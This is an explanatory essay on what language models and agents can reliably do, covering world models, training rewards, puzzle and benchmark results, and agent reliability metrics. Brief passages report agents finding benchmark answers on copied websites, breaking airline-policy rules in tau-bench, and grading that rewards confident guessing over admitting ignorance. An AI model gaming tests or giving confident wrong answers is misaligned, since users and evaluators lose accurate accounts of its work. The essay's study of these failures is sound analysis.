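Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that predicting text can't produce an adequate world model, an internal model that can predict what an action will do. In his view, language models have poor grounding, meaning that their words or plans are poorly connected to what is in an image, a scene or the physical world.

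LeCun has illustrated the argument with an estimate of how much a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. LeCun concludes that most human knowledge of the world comes from the senses and that much of it never gets written down. He proposes training models to make abstract predictions of how a scene will develop, leaving out unpredictable detail.

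The calculation compares quantities of data, which is a poor guide to how useful the data is. Visual input is nearly identical from one moment to the next, and blind children learn how objects behave without it. But they can touch things and move around, so their example is not evidence that text would be enough.

Developers now train leading models on images as well as text. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) lists three traditional doubts about using language models to control robots: they are too slow, have poor spatial intelligence and lack causal and physical understanding. He writes that these limitations are "starting to melt away" in models such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, but that the robots they control still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

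One of Robocurve's tests supports him. Understanding Robots reports that the success rate for placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with GPT-6 Astra. Berman and colleagues also replaced a robot's camera images with written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently getting spatial information from the images that the descriptions left out, which is a modest form of grounding.

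Results from RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, fit LeCun's view better. GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it excelled at tasks needing general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and did poorly at tasks needing precision. The best specialised models showed the opposite pattern. Astra's lead therefore depended on the mix of tasks, and a few more precision tasks could have put another model first.

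Robot foundation models, which developers train on many tasks and sometimes many types of robot, offer some support to both sides. Many start from a language model, so knowledge learned from text is evidently useful for acting. But they also need a lot of physical data. Figure's model completed 56% of its home trials when trained with the company's dataset of human behaviour, and 9% when trained without it.

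Autonomous vehicles are weaker evidence against LeCun than they may seem. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, which shows that a machine can predict and act in a complicated physical setting. But they rely on driving data and several kinds of sensor, and LeCun has never denied that machines can learn from such data. Driving also mostly involves avoiding contact, which the models in the humanoid test could already do in the warehouse.

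Success in computer games has a similar limit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which can reasonably be called a world model. However, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that each game is a closed system in which the same action always has the same effect. Physical objects are less predictable, and the same grip on a wet plate may hold one time and slip the next.

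The strongest evidence against LeCun's claim would be if a model trained only on text handled unfamiliar objects as reliably as a specialised robot model. The test could run in a simulator that gives the model the scene as coordinates and contact readings and pauses while it responds, so that poor vision or slow responses don't affect the result. Success by a model trained on large amounts of video would be weaker evidence, because LeCun already expects such data to help.

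His critics' position would be hard to defend if general-purpose models kept improving at mathematics and planning but not at handling objects, despite good control software and more training on images. The laundry task could provide evidence of this if several more generations of models scored zero on it while a person operating the same simulated hands succeeded.

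## How training data and rewards decide what a model is good at

Figure's household robots did far better when the company trained them on its recordings of human behaviour. A language model's abilities also depend on its training. Both main stages, text prediction and rewards for good answers, favour some skills over others.

### Predicting text

In the first stage, a training program measures how badly the model predicted each token. If the model gave the actual next token $x_t$ a probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log p$. The program adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over all $N$ tokens:

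$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Because this is an average, learning common patterns lowers it most. Suppose that learning a pattern would lower the penalty by 1 wherever the pattern applies. The average would fall by 0.01 if the pattern applies to one token in 100, but by only 0.00001 if it applies to one in 100,000. A large network can still learn many rare patterns, especially if they resemble common ones, but it usually learns them later and less reliably.

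McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that this stage has lasting effects on a model. The models of that time were better at tasks such as decoding a simple cipher when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. Those models are long out of date, but the training method is still used.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

The second stage includes reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and training makes the better attempts more probable. It works best with a verifiable reward, a training signal from an automatic check of the answer, such as a passing test or a correct number. In one common version, each attempt $i$ gets a weight equal to its reward $r_i$ minus the average reward $\bar r$ of all the attempts:

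$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Suppose two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each attempt's reward gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. This method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

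Karpathy attributes AI's uneven progress to verifiable rewards. According to The Decoder, he thinks models improve fastest at programming and mathematics because a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, while fields such as writing and consulting have no clear measure to train against. In his view, a task is easier to automate if someone can check the result, whether or not they can specify how to do it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a universal verifier that would extend this kind of training to every field, but nothing concrete had come of it by the following spring.

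The contrast between proofs and prose fits Karpathy's argument. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same newsletter called AI models "remarkably bad" at writing. If that commentator's opinion is right, the amount of training text can't be the reason, because models see far more prose than Lean. Training a model to predict text rewards typical prose, whether or not it is good, and no program can reliably tell typical prose from good prose.

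Karpathy's argument doesn't explain why models still lose count of identical items. A program could generate any number of lists and check every answer, yet counting capacity fell sharply between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. His claim is about which tasks developers can improve in this way, so it doesn't predict which ones they will choose to include. Counting commas has little commercial value, and a model with a code tool can often use that instead.

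### A model that can't finish a solved puzzle

Researchers can't easily trace a commercial model's errors to its training data, because companies don't publish the data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order.

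Bhatia wrote each solution as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 17: the 15 tiles, the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 tokens give the starting position. Each later token is the tile that moves next, until a full stop marks the puzzle as solved. He generated a million random starting positions, solved each one with a conventional algorithm, and trained the model to predict the next token in these solutions. To make it play, he gave it the 16 tokens of a new position and took its most probable next token as the first move. He then added that move to the sequence and repeated the process.

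On 3,000 new random positions, the model reproduced the algorithm's exact solution 2,996 times, solved two in a different way and failed to solve the other two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible positions.

Then Bhatia gave it a position one move away from the solution. The model made a few moves and tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a puzzle that was already solved, where it only had to output a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

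The reason is that random positions are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random positions have a 72% chance of including none that close. The chance that they include the solved position itself is about one in ten million.

Every training solution ended with an almost solved puzzle, so the model had seen a million final moves. But those moves always came after a scrambled starting position and, usually, dozens of other moves. The model had almost certainly never seen an ordered position at the start of a training example. It had apparently learned to continue the algorithm's solutions without learning a general way to tell whether the tiles were in order.

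Reinforcement learning on random positions probably wouldn't have helped, because the easy positions would have come up just as rarely, even though a program can check perfectly whether a puzzle is solved. A test on random positions wouldn't have revealed the fault either, so a model can score 99.9% and still fail at the easiest cases.

A commercial model learns from a much wider range of text, which surely includes finished puzzles, so the experiment doesn't explain any particular error in ChatGPT or Claude. But it shows that imitation alone can produce this kind of unevenness, even when there is no fault in the data or the training program.

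### The same problems in obscure programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) looked for a similar effect in leading models. They wrote 80 programming problems in four tiers of 20, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. They asked models to solve the problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which people invented mostly for amusement. A solution counted only if its output was exactly right in all six test cases. Answers were equally easy to check in every language.

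| Language | What a program looks like | Public GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | Ordinary code | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, which can run in different directions | 86 | 11.2% |
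| Unlambda | Functions that act on other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, had each language's full documentation but no web access. GPT-5.4 earned the top score, 11.2% in Befunge-98, by solving nine problems, all from the easiest tier. It had up to five rounds to run its program, see the output or error message and revise the code. Showing the models three solved examples instead raised their average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

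Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to missing training data. They argue that these languages have so little commercial value that no developer has a reason to train on them. If so, EsoLang-Bench adds a condition to Karpathy's argument: models improve quickly at a checkable task only if developers train on it. Developers may also need to teach models the basics first. No model solved a single Whitespace problem in eight attempts, so reinforcement learning would have had no successes to reinforce.

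EsoLang-Bench shows that skill in Python doesn't transfer immediately to an unfamiliar language, but this may be true of people as well. A good Python programmer who had just read the manual for Befunge-98 might not do much better than the models after five revisions. But the programmer could practise for a week and remember what they had learned, while the models started from the documentation each time.

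Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are also difficult in themselves, and their results don't separate this difficulty from unfamiliarity. Whitespace has more public projects than Befunge-98 but a much lower score. Sharma and Chopra group Whitespace with the scarcest languages and Befunge-98 with the better-covered ones, which contradicts their own project counts. Some of the zeros may come from their interpreter, which rejected Whitespace programs that contained visible characters, although the language normally treats these as comments.

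A better test would use a newly invented language that is as easy to write as Python. It should also include newer models, since GPT-6 Astra came out about six months after GPT-5.4.

### Unfamiliar games

If models could do only what their training data covered, they should do badly at entirely new games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 such games. The player sees only a grid of coloured cells and a list of available actions. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the median for people who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than that median.

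ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning only that at least two people completed each one. On the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness was 0.5% in March 2026. It rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's score comes from a different, semi-private set, but it is probably higher than an ordinary person would get.

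Astra scored 99.9% with the harness that uses OpenAI's own features, which differs from the standard one in what the model can remember. OpenAI explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The other harness keeps the reasoning and summarizes the history when it gets too long (called compaction). In OpenAI's own test on the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

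Astra's score depended more on keeping its reasoning than on doing a lot of it. According to ARC Prize, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning off and OpenAI's features on, but 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting in the standard harness. Within the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% at the low setting. Perhaps with reasoning off, the model put more of what it had worked out into the notes it could keep.

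The 99.9% score is therefore evidence that Astra missed most of its points in the standard harness because it lost its memory, and that it could work out the rules when it kept its reasoning. The result is fair in one important respect, because the people who played these games also kept their thoughts between moves. But ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to succeed in the standard harness too, where it must decide for itself what to write down, which is also a useful skill and one Astra was worse at.

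Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

The choice of harness also affects which model comes first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news article from December, gives scores for newer models in the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* page supplies the higher scores, apparently from harnesses with the providers' own features:

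| | Standard harness | Higher listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only reproduce what they have seen. However, the games may have resembled ones in the training data, even though their details were new. Developers had 25 public examples from March and could have built thousands of similar games for training, since a program can easily check whether a player has won.

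In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) noted that earlier models used the correct colour codes for its older puzzles although the prompt hadn't mentioned them, which suggests that they had trained on such puzzles. The competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that leading models' reasoning was still limited by the knowledge they had acquired in training. The report predates the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, so it doesn't show how the newer models achieved them.

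A model can solve most of the older puzzles and still do badly at the games. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize.

### Three ways a failure disappears

When a model stops making a well-known mistake, its general ability may have improved, its developers may have trained it on that kind of task, or someone may have added a tool to its harness. All three can make a product more useful, but they lead to different expectations about how well the model will handle the next unfamiliar task.

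| Cause of the improvement | Same model without the new tool | New variants of the task | Related tasks without special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader ability | Still succeeds | Mostly succeeds | Also improve |
| Targeted training | Still succeeds | Succeeds if they resemble the training examples | Improve little |
| Added tools | Fails again | Succeeds where the tool works | Improve only if the tool helps |

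The effect of a tool is the easiest to measure, because researchers can change the harness without changing the network. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using models already available in July. In their harness, the model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against its record of past moves, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% in this harness, compared with 13.3% in the standard one.

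The 95.35% score is somewhat favorable. Zeng and colleagues reported it themselves, used games that were already public, and reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting, keeping the better result. Even so, the model gained 82 points without further training, and it still had to discover the rules of the games because the harness didn't supply them. This means that the model already had much of the necessary ability, and that an added tool can reveal an ability as well as make up for a missing one.

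Targeted training and broader ability are harder to tell apart, because both change the network. The best evidence comes from testing new variants of a task. For example, ChatGPT failed on "cranberry" after it had learned to answer correctly for "strawberry", which is what narrow training on a famous question would produce. Bhatia's model would allow a cleaner experiment. Adding enough easy positions to its training data would probably fix its failure on them, but the fix would be narrow if the model still failed on another kind of unusual position.

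Variants are most informative when nobody could have trained on them. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no reason to train on their esoteric languages, but publishing a benchmark gives developers a reason. If a later model scored 80% in Befunge-98, researchers would need to test that model on a language invented after its release before attributing the gain to broader ability.

An added tool can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, because both scores come from the standard harness. The semi-private games make memorised solutions unlikely, but they don't rule out training on similar games. ARC-AGI-4 may be a better test, because it is meant to require new ideas as well as the discovery of rules. ARC Prize hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. Models released before ARC-AGI-4 can't have trained on its public examples, so their scores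 will be better evidence of broader ability than those of later models, if the harness lets them keep their reasoning.

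## Getting the same task right every time

A model that can do a task may not succeed every time. When Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 some facts about the user, the model answered the car-wash question correctly in 6 of 20 attempts. If a benchmark had asked the question only once, the result would have depended on luck. Averaging over many questions makes the total score steadier, but it doesn't show whether the model would fail the same questions next time.

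Suppose that two agents handle requests from customers and both score 80%. The steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries. Repeating the tasks separates them. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, then for that task

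$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Another measure, outcome consistency, compares the attempts at each task with one another. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded, and there are $T$ tasks, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if every attempt has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed.

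| | Accuracy | pass@3 | pass^3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Erratic agent | 0.80 | 0.992 | 0.512 | 0.36 |

The steady agent is easier to leave unsupervised because its operator can learn which requests it fails and send those to staff, while the erratic agent can fail on any request. But if a program can check each result and trigger another attempt, the erratic agent is more useful, since it will eventually solve nearly every request.

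An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so a high consistency score doesn't mean the agent succeeds. Using few runs also inflates an erratic agent's score. With $K$ runs per task, the measured score averages $(2p-1)^2 + 4p(1-p)/K$, so five runs would give the erratic agent about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all. They released the study in February and later added newer models, bringing the total to 15, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in spring 2026.

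Rabanser and colleagues tested all the models as agents with tools on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require steps such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent talks to simulated airline customers and changes their bookings, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

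| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Five runs per task, compared by outcome, actions, order of actions and cost |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Accuracy with faulty tools, new data formats or reworded requests, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
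| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | GPT-4o reads a record of the work and grades any violations |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because a rare disaster would hardly affect an average. It would hardly affect the safety score either, because that score equals 1 minus the product of the share of cases with a violation and the average severity. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a safety score of 0.96, although the model broke a rule in about one case in 16, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. With so few tasks, this average severity is based on only a handful of violations.

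### Why the same request can end differently

The software that runs a model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature parameter to zero makes it pick the most probable token every time. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, but Rabanser and colleagues used it wherever they could, and the outcomes still varied.

One reason is rounding. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one ranks first. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token, so a tiny difference can lead an agent to take different steps. On GAIA, the websites an agent visits can also change between runs.

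Rewording a request can also lower an agent's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways that imitated real users, with typos and abbreviations. One rewritten question was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their scores, the 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of their normal accuracy. Some of the loss may have come from GPT-4o's rewrites, if they left out or blurred a detail.

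Changes in data format reduced accuracy less. When the researchers renamed fields in the airline's database and rewrote times such as 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM, 13 of the 15 agents kept at least 90% of their accuracy.

Tool faults seemed to matter least, with eight agents losing no accuracy at all, but the test was mild. The researchers simulated a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in 20% of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, the software around the tool then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovering. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail:

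$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

If the experiments followed this code, only about one call in 50 failed from the agent's point of view. The results are therefore weak evidence that agents can cope with unreliable tools.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

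Part of this contrast comes from how reliability is scored. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest, because an agent that fails nearly every time is consistent. Weak agents therefore start with fairly high reliability scores, which leaves less room for those scores to improve.

Comparing two OpenAI models on τ-bench shows how much the choice of scale matters. The figures for the older model come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

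| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Outcome consistency alone | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |

The gap to a perfect score shrank by 48% for accuracy and about 40% for reliability, a fairly small difference. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by only 0.08. The gap for outcome consistency shrank by only 17%, and even this small gain is uncertain, because one task changing from a 3–2 split to five identical results would have produced it.

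GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is almost the same as that of the two imaginary agents. In a test with five runs, the steady agent would have an outcome consistency of 1 and the erratic one about 0.49. GPT-5.5 scored 0.829, about two-thirds of the way from the erratic agent to the steady one. Most of its failures on τ-bench are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, but a substantial minority are due to chance.

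The case for stagnation is stronger on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable, according to Princeton. Princeton's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended web research leaves more ways to go wrong. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

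The final version of the study corrected two problems. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, which made agents look more erratic than they were. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers, for instance on websites that host copies of the benchmark, so the researchers blocked these routes. As of late November 2026, their tracker still had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

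### Newer models on scientific images

VIALS-AA does cover these models. It is the test of scientific images on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 used far more tool calls than GPT-6.1 Sol for a similar score. Artificial Analysis ran each of its 161 tasks three times in November 2026, giving the models tools to run code and inspect images. The headline score is pass^3, which means a model gets credit for a task only if all three answers are right.

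Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on pass^3, answering 103 tasks (64%) correctly all three times. GPT-6 Astra did so on 101, so the order of the two could easily be chance. Astra was much more consistent than Kimi K3.1 Pro, although each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once. Astra scored 63% on pass^3 and Kimi 45%. Kimi was right on some attempts and wrong on others for about 30% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for Astra.

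Even Kimi can do many tasks dependably, though its results vary on others. It got 45% of tasks right three times in a row. If it had the same chance of success on every task, that figure would be only 5%, because solving three-quarters of tasks at least once would imply a 37% chance per attempt.

A high price doesn't guarantee consistency either. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% at $0.06 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% at about thirty times the cost.

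### Confidence and guessing

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to work with if it can indicate when it is likely to be wrong. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it solves about 80% of the tasks on which it claims 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort $N$ tasks into groups by stated confidence. If group $b$ has $n_b$ tasks, average confidence $\bar c_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$, then

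$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert$$

An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task and solves 60% of them scores 0.70.

Calibration alone doesn't identify the errors. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and claims 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

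Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

Their predictability score, which combines the two qualities, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. This score also depends on accuracy. An agent that matched GPT-5.5's 79.5% accuracy on τ-bench and always claimed 79.5% confidence would score $1 - 0.795 \times 0.205 = 0.837$. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, so its task-by-task ratings were barely more useful than its average accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, worse than the 0.761 it would have earned by always claiming 60.3%, its average accuracy. Higher accuracy alone would account for about half of the improvement between the two models.

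In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that the usual way of grading encourages confident errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can therefore expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

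$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

which is positive only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing pays above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 3, above 75%.

The same incentive can arise in training with verifiable rewards. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, guesses right twice and answers "I don't know" six times. If only right answers earn a reward, training reinforces the lucky guesses and makes "I don't know" less likely.

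Benchmarks still mostly reward guessing. GAIA gives credit only for the exact answer. Even VIALS-AA gives no credit for declining to answer, although a guess with a 30% chance of success has less than a 3% chance of being right three times. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a partial exception, AA-Omniscience, which is one component of its overall index. Accuracy and the avoidance of made-up answers are scored separately, but accuracy has twice the weight.

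Evidence about the effect on models is mixed. Peter Kirgis, one of Rabanser's co-authors, reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 guessed less than OpenAI's older o3 on a web-search benchmark and was right more often when it did answer (Princeton, *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*). This fits OpenAI's claim to have improved calibration, but it doesn't show that a change in grading caused the improvement.

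The recent gains in calibration count against a strong version of the argument, because they happened while most benchmarks still rewarded only accuracy. Developers can evidently improve calibration despite this, perhaps by training for it directly. But the agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study rated their confidence after finishing the task, so a model could have answered wrongly and then given a suitably low rating. To test the argument properly, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in the penalty for wrong answers, then compare how often each guessed.

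### When voting helps

The simplest remedy for an erratic agent is to run it several times and take the most common answer. If a yes-or-no question has an 80% chance of a right answer and the attempts are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

and a majority of five with probability 0.942. Voting doesn't help the steady agent at all, because its attempts never disagree. It does harm when the agent is usually wrong. If the chance of a right answer is 40%, a vote of three lowers it to 35%. Voting pushes each such question toward always right or always wrong, so it can make an agent more consistent and less accurate at the same time. (With open-ended questions, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers are all different.)

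On VIALS-AA, a vote among Kimi's three attempts could have solved some of the 30% of tasks on which its results varied, but none of the quarter that it failed every time.

These calculations fail when attempts share the same error. Without a system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got Jo's car-wash question wrong every time, so voting among its attempts could not have produced the right answer. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones, as they did on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical results on voting assume independent errors, while language models often share training data.

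Voting is also awkward when the agent has to act. An airline can't refund a customer five times to see which amount comes up most often, so the agent would have to make its attempts on a copy of the database.

### Checking answers and declining to give them

If a perfect check can pick out the right answer, a single success is enough, and the erratic agent's success rate with three attempts rises to its pass@3 of 99.2%. Tests for computer programs sometimes come close to this. Princeton's *SAgE* page lists research on what happens when the check is imperfect. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, and that the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

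$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $f = 0.1$, this is 98% on a task the agent solves 80% of the time but 17% on one it solves 2% of the time. More attempts don't raise these figures, because each new attempt at a hard task can also produce a wrong answer that is accepted.

The checker may also be prone to the same errors as the agent. If an agent makes an error in 10% of cases and an independent checker misses 10% of errors, 1% of cases end in an undetected error. If the checker misses half of the errors because it tends to make the same ones, the figure is 5%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often they all fail.

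One VIALS-AA task shows how an agent can repeat the same mistake each time it checks its work. The models had to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, labelled 22, from its height in an image. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times and drew grids and reference lines, but it seems to have measured the printed label and its arrow instead of the spot. It answered 50–70 kilodaltons, but the correct range was 40–50. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the label and the spot separately, at about 53 and 48.7 kilodaltons, and got the answer right.

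An agent can also abstain, either by leaving a question unanswered or by passing it to a person, which takes that person's time. Pan and colleagues argue that abstaining should count as reliable behaviour when the agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. Air Canada's chatbot instead gave a wrong answer, telling a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

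Abstention helps more when an agent's confidence better separates its successes from its failures, a property called discrimination. Suppose an agent would get 80 of 100 tasks right and abstains from the 20 on which it is least confident. If its confidence perfectly separates successes from failures, all 80 remaining answers are right. If its confidence is unrelated to success, about 64 of the 80 are right, so the success rate is still about 80%.

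GPT-5.5's discrimination on τ-bench is 0.72, so abstaining when its confidence is low would remove a larger share of its errors than of its right answers, but many errors would remain. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker, with 80.0% accuracy across both benchmarks, has a discrimination of only 0.54. Its operator would gain little by sending low-confidence cases to staff, because those cases would have nearly the same share of errors as the rest.

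## Long tasks, planning and accumulated error

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, it succeeds half the time on tasks of $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps. That is 69 steps when $p$ is 99% and 693 steps when $p$ is 99.9%. A gain that would hardly show up on a test of single steps therefore lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

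Real tasks are usually more forgiving. A programmer who misspells a variable gets an error message and corrects it. If an agent makes an error with probability $e$ at each step and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its chance of completing $n$ steps becomes

$$\big(1-e(1-r)\big)^n$$

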